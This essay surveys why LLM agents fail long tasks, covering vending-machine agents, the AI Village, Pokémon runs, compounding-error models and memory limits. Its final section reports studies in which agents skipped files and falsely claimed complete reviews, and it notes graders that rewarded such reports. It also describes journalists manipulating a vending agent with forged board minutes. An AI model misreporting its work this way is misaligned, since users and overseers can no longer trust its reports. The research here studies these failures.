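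Wall Street Journal reporters, who had a machine in their newsroom, manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, partly by forging the minutes of a board meeting. By June 2026, a similar trick failed on another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break it. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the conference, though the goods arrived just in time.

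Petersson told Lichtenberg that the office vending machine now did so well that he doubted humans could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, and his company, Andon Labs, has had less success with its more ambitious businesses. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna runs a shop, Andon Market, with two human workers. Luna chose them, and Andon Labs formally employs them. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an SFGate report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

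In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and run them in the real world. In early December 2026, eight of the businesses listed on its page had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. Many new businesses lose money at first, but these agents have also found hardly any customers so far.

### The AI Village

In April 2025 AI Digest, a research initiative, gave four agents a computer each and a shared chat room, and told them to raise as much money for charity as they could. The project, called the AI Village, has run ever since, with changing goals. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer while it grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours.

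According to *How the AI Village Works*, the harness sends the model a screenshot, carries out the click or other action the model chooses, and repeats with a new screenshot. The prompt also includes recent events and a memory file the agent writes itself. The agent adds a summary to this file after each session, according to Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*. An agent that records something false may therefore read it as fact in later sessions.

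False reports are a recurring problem. AI Digest's *Village blog* describes the agents' "errors, hallucinations, and lies", and an experiment on human subjects in which they lost one of the conditions. But the agents also organised an event in a park that brought together 23 people. Some of their work reached people who had not asked for it. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 sent a thank-you email to Rob Pike, a well-known software engineer, who was furious. The programmer Simon Willison later investigated the email.

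Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reported that the four original agents raised about $2,000 in 30 days. The Village repeated the goal in 2026 with 12 agents, and one of them, gemini-3-1-pro, announced a total of $205 from five donors in its post *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*. That was not the final figure, but Tekofsky titled her later post on the subject "More capable AI, less money raised".

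The newer agents raised less money, but that does not show they were worse at the job. The first season's agents were not really working alone, because their chat room was full of humans, who were also possible donors. In 2026 the agents communicated more with one another and less with people, according to the summary in PulseAugur's *AI agents raise less money for charity despite increased capabilities*. The novelty had probably worn off as well. Adam Binksmith, one of the organisers, told Shaastra that the Village is not a controlled experiment.

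### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

*Pokémon Red* is a children's game in which the player explores towns and caves, solves puzzles and wins battles. David Hershey of Anthropic built a harness that lets Claude play it on a public livestream. The model looks at the screen, chooses which buttons to press and keeps its own notes.

The early runs in 2025 went wrong because of bad notes and loops. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes how Claude deleted its notes on a cave called Mt. Moon because it wrongly believed it had got through. Another promising run ended in an endless loop because Claude didn't realise it had to talk to a character called Bill.

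*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the later models played. Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., an office building with many floors, and another 50,000 to get out. It needed a key card lying on the floor, but it treated items on the ground as worthless and often mistook the card for an unimportant character. After weeks of searching the same floors, it picked the card up for no clear reason. The next big obstacle, a mansion with switches that open and close barriers, took 112,000 steps, during which it kept writing its mistakes into its notes.

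Opus 4.5 eventually got stuck in Victory Road, a cave near the end where the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. Opus 4.6 started over and reached the same cave in only 30,000 steps, but was stuck there for months. Opus 4.7 got through and finished the game in May 2026.

The post mainly credits better vision, which let Opus 4.7 see the switches. Opus 4.7 also gave up failing approaches sooner. One viewer disagreed about the earlier failures, arguing in the comments that Opus 4.6 could see the switch tile but often dismissed it as decoration. The viewer recalled that Opus 4.6 had once written down what a switch looked like, then deleted the note while tidying its memory. If so, the puzzle exposed weaknesses in reasoning and memory as well as vision.

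Hershey also changed the harness between models. Opus 4.7 could zoom in on the screen, save screenshots and enter more button presses in one step, so its step counts are not comparable with those of earlier models. But it no longer had a second Claude watching for loops. Nobody seems to have run the older models in the new harness, which would have shown how much these changes mattered. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches a Pokémon to dig its way out of a cave, because earlier models had often lost progress by escaping that way.

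Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the companion game, *Pokémon Blue*, a year earlier, in May 2025, but with more help from its harness. A Gemini model finished again around March 2026 with a harness comparable to Claude's. It had no minimap, no ready-made helper agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles, and no data on which tiles it could walk on, although it could still write programs to plan its routes. Nobody has to touch the controls in a run with such aids, because whoever built the harness has already solved part of the game. Both Claude and Gemini also had help from walkthroughs of the game in their training data.

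## Do small errors add up until a long task fails?

An agent can be right at almost every step and still fail most long tasks. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. The chance falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, called the half-life, as in radioactive decay.

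| Accuracy per step | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 0.6% | practically 0% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

In Xiao's experience, small AutoGPT jobs commonly took about fifty steps. If every step had been necessary, an agent that got each one right 95% of the time would have finished one job in thirteen, even though most of its steps would have looked fine to someone watching.

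The same arithmetic also gives reason for optimism, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An agent can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s, and this number grows very quickly as p approaches 1. Raising accuracy from 80% to 80.5% adds about a tenth of a step to the half-life, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% doubles the half-life from 69 steps to 138. Both gains look equally small on a test of single steps, so a series of AI models could seem to be levelling off on short tests while the tasks they can finish keep getting much longer.

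### LeCun's argument about tokens

The best-known version of the argument counts tokens instead of steps. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Meta, put it on a slide for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). He defined e as the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He concluded that models of this kind "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He preferred a design that would predict the results of possible actions and search for a good sequence before acting.

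If this were right, agents would hardly work at all. Xiao assumed that a single AutoGPT step produces a 1,600-token reply. With one fatal error per thousand tokens, a reply of that length would be correct only 20% of the time.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions its three assumptions: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error can be undone. The first is doubtful for text, because grammar or the preceding words nearly determine many tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes two error rates, one for a small number of key tokens and a much lower one for the rest. If a 1,000-token text has 50 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are always right, the whole text is correct 61% of the time. If every token had a 1% chance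 of error, the whole text would be correct only 0.004% of the time.

Steps are a better unit than tokens for counting an agent's errors, because the harness returns a result after each action. The agent may see from that result that something has gone wrong, so the assumption that errors are permanent matters most.

### When the agent can repair its errors

An agent that makes an error on 2% of its steps has a 13% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. If it repairs nine errors in ten without using extra steps, only 0.2% of its steps do lasting damage, and its chance of success rises to 82%. Avoiding nine errors in ten would have the same effect, so you can't tell from the success rate alone whether an agent makes few errors or repairs most of them.

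Real repairs take extra steps, and those can go wrong too. If each repair takes ten steps, with the same error and repair rates as the other steps, the chance of success is 78%, so the extra steps lower it only a little. If each repair takes fifty steps, the chance drops to 45%.

How much damage an error does also depends on the task. Few mistakes in *Pokémon Red* are irreversible, so Claude could spend tens of thousands of steps stuck in one building and still get out.

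### Ord's half-life for agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, applies this idea to METR's data on 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Like METR, Ord measures a task's length by the minutes a skilled human needs to complete it. He proposes that each agent has a constant chance of failing per human-minute, which would make its 50% time horizon its half-life. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

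The curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He did not claim that the rate was exactly constant, or that the pattern would hold for other kinds of task.

Human success rates in METR's data did not fit the curve. They were about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would give a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's essay mistakenly gives 6.25%, which understates the gap.) Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes. But as Ord pointed out, the human curve also combines people of different abilities, and that alone would make it fall more slowly.

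If the failure rate is constant, as Ord proposed, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data.

### Tasks of uneven difficulty

GPT-5 is further from what a constant failure rate would predict. METR put its 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, when a constant rate would make them about three times shorter. The ratio for a single model is not very reliable, though. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted METR's data with different weights, and its curve for GPT-5 implies a ratio of about 0.29.

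A low ratio means that agents fail more often on short tasks than the half-life predicts, and less often on long ones. One possible explanation is that the failure rate falls as a run goes on, so an agent that survives the beginning is fairly safe afterwards. Ord adopted this view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, giving up the constant rate after a reanalysis of METR's data. The reanalysis used a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success at length t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). This is the half-life formula when k is 1, but if k is below 1, the failure rate falls with time. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, which gives a ratio of 0.15, and came to about 0.37 for people.

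The other reading is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half 30 hours. Pooled together, the tasks give a 50% horizon of about 130 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 22, a ratio of 0.16. The hard tasks cause failures even at short lengths. At two hours the agent fails nearly all of them, and its remaining successes come from the easy tasks, where it seldom fails. The failure rate seems to fall with length only because the tasks the agent has not yet failed are increasingly the easy ones. Ord had described this possibility in a footnote to his first essay.

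METR's results support this reading. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64. Whether GPT-5 could do a two-hour task therefore depended mostly on the task, and much less on whether a random slip ruined the run.

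Task difficulty can also create a misleading link between long runs and failure, because agents take more steps on hard problems and fail at them more often. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a comparison of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which the usual association between long runs and failure reversed once they controlled for task difficulty.

Zhao proved that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether the failure rate changes during a task. A curve that seems to show a falling rate is equally consistent with a constant rate across tasks of uneven difficulty, or with a rate that rises during each task. Repeated runs of the same task add some information. When Zhao used them, the five strongest models in METR's older dataset seemed to have rising failure rates. In the newer dataset, the apparent rise depended on the method, and it disappeared when he kept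 only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

Choosing the wrong curve matters a lot to anyone who needs high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, its 99% horizon is two minutes with a constant failure rate, but about seven seconds with a k of 0.6. Ord now calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

The simple formula, pⁿ, fits better when researchers vary only the number of steps and keep the kind of step the same. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) uses 10,664 runs to compare three shapes of decline across 36 combinations of model and task. The pⁿ shape fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, the decline was more sudden, with strong models almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing.

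### Does accuracy hold steady during a run?

To rule out planning and knowledge as causes of failure, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that supplied both. The knowledge was a dictionary, kept in the prompt, that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. The plan was a sequence of these words. At each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

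All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted considerably longer, although the small ones had all the knowledge the task needed. So execution errors can stop a long task even when someone supplies a perfect plan.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, contrary to the formula. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the model's earlier answers in the prompt so that a chosen proportion were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect, so the length of the prompt alone caused them little trouble. Accuracy fell as the proportion of errors in the history rose, and larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.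 They suggest it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering and have had further training on scored tasks, did not show the effect. The Qwen3 thinking models were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Removing old turns from the prompt helped ordinary models, but that works only when the next step depends on little of the history. Asking models to check their earlier answers had mixed results because the checks were long and contained errors themselves.

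Adding numbers is very different from running a shop, so Sinha and colleagues also read existing notes on failed agent runs. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are rough, because an agent may repeat a bad search for other reasons. Still, they match the behaviour of the 2023 agents, which kept running the same broken script even though the prompt contained evidence that it had failed.

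Zhao found a different effect, which thinking does not remove. Models made more errors on the same steps when those steps were part of a longer task. The task was a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result, and the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when they were half of the longer one. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the same 48 steps when they were part of a 96-step task. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate fell back to about that of the short task.

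These are artificial tasks, and Zhao tested only two fairly small models, but the results show that the accuracy of a step can depend on the length of the task around it. Raising an agent's per-step accuracy on short tasks to the nth power may therefore overestimate its chance of completing an n-step task. The results also suggest that splitting a long job into short ones could help, provided that something can check the result passed from one to the next.

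### Errors come in clusters

The assumption that errors are independent also fits real runs poorly. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, work at a computer terminal and biological data analysis. In the software and terminal runs, where each step was labeled right or wrong, a step was about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses a milder measure, whether a step departs from the usual successful path, and finds that one departure raises the chance of another at the next step by 22.7 percentage points.

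When an agent's errors cluster, more of its long runs are free of mistakes than you would expect from its average error rate. Take an agent that errs 3% of the time after a correct step and 36% of the time after a wrong one, so that its average error rate is about 4.5%. If its errors were independent at that rate, 10% of its 50-step runs would have no mistakes. With clustering, about 22% have none, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. If one mistake is enough to ruin a task, the chance of failure depends on the 3% rate of first mistakes, which the average overstates.

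*Beyond pass@1* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion. It reports that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would allow, and infers that errors are positively correlated and that this correlation makes long tasks exponentially worse. The observation may well be right, but correlation alone cannot explain it. If the average error rate stays the same, clustering the errors leaves more runs with no errors at all. For success to fall faster than it would with independent errors, the error rate has to rise during the task, as it does with self-conditioning. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a fall on repetitive tasks, typically after 10 to 300 items, which is far too few to fill a context window.

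Clustered errors are harder to recover from because several wrong steps in a row are harder to undo than one, and the agent that has just made a mistake has to notice it itself. The calculation in which an agent repairs nine errors in ten assumes that every error is equally easy to fix. If a few errors lead to long bad stretches, some runs can fail to recover even when the average repair rate is the same.

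### How far this cause has eroded

Agents now make far fewer errors per step than in 2023, and they fix more of the ones they make. Compounding errors therefore limit them much less on work that exposes mistakes quickly, but remain a serious problem where a wrong step produces no error message.

The clearest figures on the error rate come from another of Sinha and colleagues' tests, in which a model had to add a list of numbers in one turn. They measured the longest list it could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not get past six numbers. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 additions. Real actions are harder than additions, so this is not an estimate of how often an agent makes mistakes at work. But by LeCun's argument, any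 model that writes one token after another should have trouble at this length, and these models still write that way.

Agents have also become better at repairing their mistakes. METR's original study compared failed runs by a GPT-4 model from late 2023 with failed runs by a later model, and found the later one markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the same action. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that newer agents using a desktop computer repaired more of their errors unaided, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing 45.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repairing 65.9%. If agents made errors on 2% of steps and repairs took no extra steps, that difference would raise the chance of completing 100 steps from 33% to 50%. Both repair rates are well short of nine in ten, and on web tasks agents repaired only 32.8% of errors. Agents that noticed a mistake usually did so after about one step,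 but some repairs took dozens more.

Rahman and colleagues report less encouraging results. After a first mistake, agents went on to complete the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. The kind of work made a large difference. Software agents often overlooked their errors but recovered anyway, because the environment soon showed that something was broken. Terminal agents noticed their errors more often but, with less helpful feedback, could not recover. This agrees with a conclusion in Chen and colleagues' survey, *The Horizon Gap*, that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information.

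Mistakes that produce no warning are especially hard to repair. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examines office-style workflows of more than 60 steps across several applications. Serious mistakes were typically wrong decisions or lost facts, not misplaced clicks. They spread for a median of 17 steps before becoming visible, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. Agents seldom recovered when they took over their own failing runs without a hint, and larger models also did poorly.

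In many failed runs, agents had evidence of a mistake but didn't act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model read 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically came less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistaken belief appeared before the end, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the study included only failed runs, these figures don't measure how often agents recover.

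Wang and colleagues describe a run, from an earlier collection, in which a small error was enough to stall the agent. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

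## Did agents forget their goal or stop too soon?

AutoGPT and BabyAGI could hardly forget their goals literally, because the harness repeated the goal whenever it asked the model to act. But they did lose the record of what they had already done. Without that record, an agent can run the same search again and again, because each time it looks like a sensible next step.

Other runs stalled even though the prompt contained everything the agent needed. The agent repeated a command that had just failed, gave up, or reported unfinished work as done. A larger context window can only help with lost information, although people tend to call all of these failures a lack of persistence. Whether an agent keeps working depends more on how developers train the model and on what makes the harness end a run.

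### How AutoGPT chose what to remember

In spring 2023, AutoGPT's code set aside 1,000 tokens for the reply and filled the rest of each prompt in a fixed order. The standing instructions came first, followed by up to ten memories from the database. If these together took more than 2,500 tokens, the code dropped memories until they fit. The remaining space went to the run's own messages, added from newest to oldest until the next one would not fit. In an 8,000-token window, that left roughly 4,500 tokens for recent history. If a step and its result took 500 tokens, the prompt held the agent's last nine steps.

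The instructions told the model to save important information to files immediately because its short-term memory was short. This worked only if the model identified what was important before the harness dropped it. Agents in AgentGPT, a similar program that ran in a web browser, also tended to forget their earlier actions after a few loops, according to its documentation.

The database was supposed to fill the gap. At each step, AutoGPT compared the agent's last nine messages with every entry in the database and retrieved the ten most similar. The agent therefore got entries that resembled its recent activity, even when it needed others. If it was stuck on a recipe website, it would tend to get records of its earlier visits to that site, and probably not the guest's allergy it had read about forty steps before.

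The stored text most similar to an agent's current situation is often not what the agent needs. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of debugging, where the agent may need an old memory of the event that caused the error, even if that memory looks nothing like the current error message. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a memory can also match the topic but be out of date or belong to a different situation.

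Xiao had a different criticism, that the database was unnecessary. A run seldom produced as many as 10,000 memories, and a program could compare them all without a database in under a second, far less time than a GPT-4 call took. Faster lookup also could not have helped an agent that was looking up the wrong thing. AutoGPT's developers later removed support for four outside databases because their own changes to the memory system had made those databases incompatible.

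Newer memory systems still do not reliably select the information an agent needs. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), many of them did better on conversation tests than keeping the long history in the prompt, but worse on many long agent tasks. The paper attributes the worse results to summaries that drop details and to search by similarity, because errors from both add up over a long task.

### Facts that are in the window but go unused

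In 2023, models did not use everything in their context window equally well, so a window large enough for the whole run would not necessarily have made retrieval unnecessary. In the "lost in the middle" experiment, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and several documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it came first or last, and markedly worse when it was in the middle.

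Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, ran a similar test with agents on live websites. They took 56 tasks that an agent had already completed and split each in two, with the second part leaving out a detail given in the first. For example, an agent might look for hotels near a certain airport and then have to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, Chung and colleagues inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

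Any unrelated history sharply reduced success. GPT-4.1 completed 44.4% of the tasks without it and only 2.7% with 150,000 tokens of it. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it acts, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. Across all history lengths, GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right website in 72% of its runs. Agents that failed in this way usually carried on with the last unrelated task, and in the most extreme case the agent concluded that it had completed that task. This failure is much closer to forgetting the goal than anything in AutoGPT's design.

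The test is harder than most single runs. Its instructions were deliberately incomplete, and the agent started the second part on a page from the last unrelated task. The test is more like using an assistant for weeks than having an agent work through one long job.

Long jobs have a milder version of the problem. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) relays findings that coding agents' performance fell faster and faster as conversations grew longer. The agents reread files they had already processed, repeated tool calls that had failed, and wrote redundant summaries that used up more of the window. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long desktop computer tasks, agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still had trouble keeping track of details over hundreds of steps, although the information had usually been available to them. In one task, an agent read the rules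 for account codes, checked the bank charges and submitted an expenses report, but lost some of the exact details when moving between applications.

The length of an agent's history seems to do less harm than its contents. When Sinha and colleagues gave the largest models a long history without errors, the models still performed almost perfectly, and in Vending-Bench the breakdowns had little to do with when the context window filled. A history full of old mistakes or unrelated tasks does much more harm than an equally long, relevant one.

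### Summaries, notes and fresh sessions

Engineers have three main ways to keep the prompt short and relevant, and each of them loses something.

Compaction, which replaces old history with a summary, lets a run continue for as long as the budget allows, but the model has to guess which details to keep. If it summarizes five specific failed repairs as "tried several fixes", the agent may well try all five again. A summary can also leave out a limit that the user set, which is a safety problem. Chung and colleagues instead kept the full history and had the model summarize what mattered for the current task before each action. Three of their four models improved at 150,000 tokens, but only modestly.

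The timing of a summary also matters. Albayaydh and colleagues describe Context-Folding, in which the agent opens a separate branch for a subtask and replaces the branch with a short summary when the subtask is done. By then the agent knows how the subtask turned out, so it should be easier to judge what to keep than it would be partway through.

Notes in files keep their exact wording no matter how often the harness compacts the run. But they help only if the agent records the right thing, keeps the file and rereads it. The Claude that played *Pokémon* deleted its notes on a cave it had not left, and agents in the AI Village could mistake their own false records for fact in later sessions.

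The most drastic method is to start a fresh session with an empty history and let the agent read the notes. This removes failed attempts that might lead the model to make more mistakes, but the agent also loses anything that nobody wrote down, like the mention of Harvard in the ARC Evals phishing run.

Notes can also carry an error from one task to the next. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared what agents can usefully keep. One version kept records of its earlier runs, another kept rules and summaries that the model had inferred from those runs, and a third kept both. They also built a version that kept only the records and wrote new guidance from them for each task when this seemed worthwhile, then threw the guidance away. These are the success rates for one of their three models, Qwen3-Coder-Next, on the chores game ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop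 and ScienceWorld, a text game about school science:

| What the agent kept from earlier tasks | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.4% | 36.0% | 27.2% |
| Inferred rules and summaries | 84.7% | 38.3% | 34.0% |
| Records of its runs | 84.4% | 50.7% | 43.8% |
| Both | 81.9% | 47.0% | 36.3% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 96.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |

Stored rules were better than no memory in all nine combinations of model and test. But adding rules to the records lowered the score in seven of the nine, sometimes only slightly. This may be partly because the rules took up prompt space that would otherwise have gone to records.

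Wang, Panaganti and Zhou also suspect a feedback loop. A mistaken rule affects how the agent acts, the record of that run goes into memory, and the model infers the same rule from the record. Deleting the original rule would not stop the loop. Their evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, so the loop is plausible but unproven.

Small context windows were a severe limit in 2023 and are now a minor one. Chung and colleagues could use prompts nearly twenty times as long as GPT-4's 8,000-token window allowed. Models' ability to find the relevant fact in a long prompt has improved more slowly. On Chung and colleagues' test, o4-mini's success rate fell to almost half its original level and GPT-4.1's fell nearly to zero, which suggests that training models to reason helps.

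Even recent models do not reliably return to a task after an interruption. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) interrupts agents that control robots and records whether they later resume the suspended task. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 57.1% of the time, and two much smaller models never did.

### Looping and giving up

AutoGPT let the model decide when to stop. According to sudoapps's *technical dive into autogpt*, the prompt included a warning that every command had a cost and an instruction to use as few steps as possible. Even so, the agents that people described in 2023 failed more often by carrying on than by stopping too soon.

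The formula in *AgentSwing* (2026) helps to separate these faults. It gives an agent's chance of success as η × ρ, where η is the chance that the agent reaches a stopping point before it runs out of steps or context, and ρ is the chance that its answer is right once it has stopped. Looping lowers η, and stopping too soon lowers ρ. Chung and colleagues sorted their runs by how they ended, so their figures give a rough estimate of both:

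| Model | Stopped by itself (η) | Right when it stopped (ρ) | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47% | 65% | 17% |
| Llama 4 | 39% | 70% | 21% |
| o4-mini | 37% | 93% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 68% | 44% |

o4-mini had nearly always finished the task when it stopped, but more than two fifths of its runs failed because it got stuck in loops. Claude looped much less, but about a third of the times it stopped, it had not finished the task. Agents in a loop had trouble getting out, even when they had been instructed to recognise loops and try something else.

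METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares 31 failed runs by the GPT-4 model with 32 by o1, a later OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Repeating failed actions was the main fault in 12 of the GPT-4 runs but only two of the o1 runs. Giving up too early was the main fault in eight of the GPT-4 runs and 16, or half, of the o1 runs. o1 did not necessarily give up more often overall, though. It completed more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, and because it rarely repeated failed actions, other faults made up a larger share of its failures.

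Taking more steps does not always help much. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 50 steps for each of 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone. Working only from screenshots, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 42 steps and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 21. Gemini failed most of its tasks, so it must often have stopped with many steps left and the task unfinished. Even so, it passed 27.8% of the tasks, while Opus passed 26.3%.

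In one of the Opus runs, the agent had to order food and then post a message in a second app. It reached the checkout, then spent its remaining steps trying to operate a small payment control and never opened the second app. When Jang and colleagues also gave it a text description of the controls on the screen, it finished the whole task in 22 steps, so its apparent stubbornness was largely difficulty operating the payment control.

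*OptionWorld* (2026), which tests personal assistants, has a similar result for persistence with people and institutions. In one simulated household, an assistant running on Anthropic's Fable completed an application for a care allowance by following up an unanswered request for authorisation, while one running on Alibaba's Qwen stalled after its requests were rejected. But this persistence did not give Fable a general lead. Each assistant completed 12 of the household's 24 tasks, and across the whole test Fable had 208 successes out of 576 and Qwen had 206.

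The failures in *OptionWorld* were also fairly consistent, with about 65% coming from tasks that the same assistant failed in all three attempts. If random lapses of effort had caused most failures, later attempts would have succeeded more often.

### Reporting unfinished work as done

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used five jobs designed to test agents' effort without testing their memory. In each job, an agent had to review a folder of files, for instance to find security problems in a billing service or to check a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files for a job fitted in every model's context window. Logs recorded which files each agent opened, and a file counted as covered if the agent saw at least one line that appeared nowhere else.

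Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed in its final report that the review was complete. In another 27.5%, it did not mention the gap, although the prompt required it to report what its review covered. It admitted the gap in only about a fifth of the incomplete reviews. The record of what the agent had opened was still in its context, so it had the evidence to report correctly.

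Smyth and colleagues had hidden defects in the files. Agents that covered every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%.

The exact rates do not apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and tangled partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they tested the jobs mainly on Claude Opus while developing them. But all twelve models misled the user in more than half of their incomplete reviews, with rates ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about the files they skipped.

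Training may be part of the cause. If a grader sees only the final report, a confident false one can score as high as a true one, and an honest admission of unfinished work may score lower. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for false claims by its model o3, whose graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps learning to admit that a task is impossible does not teach a model to admit that it skipped the tedious part of a possible one. Smyth and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

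Changing the harness helped agents do the work but not report on it accurately. When Smyth and colleagues told six of the models to delegate parts of the review to subagents, which are further copies of the model, the models covered every file more often. But they still hid the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews they left incomplete, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern of failure under all four harnesses they examined. In 72.6% of runs, the agent carried on after its first mistake or declared the task done. When nothing was visibly broken, it noticed the mistake by itself only about one time in seven.

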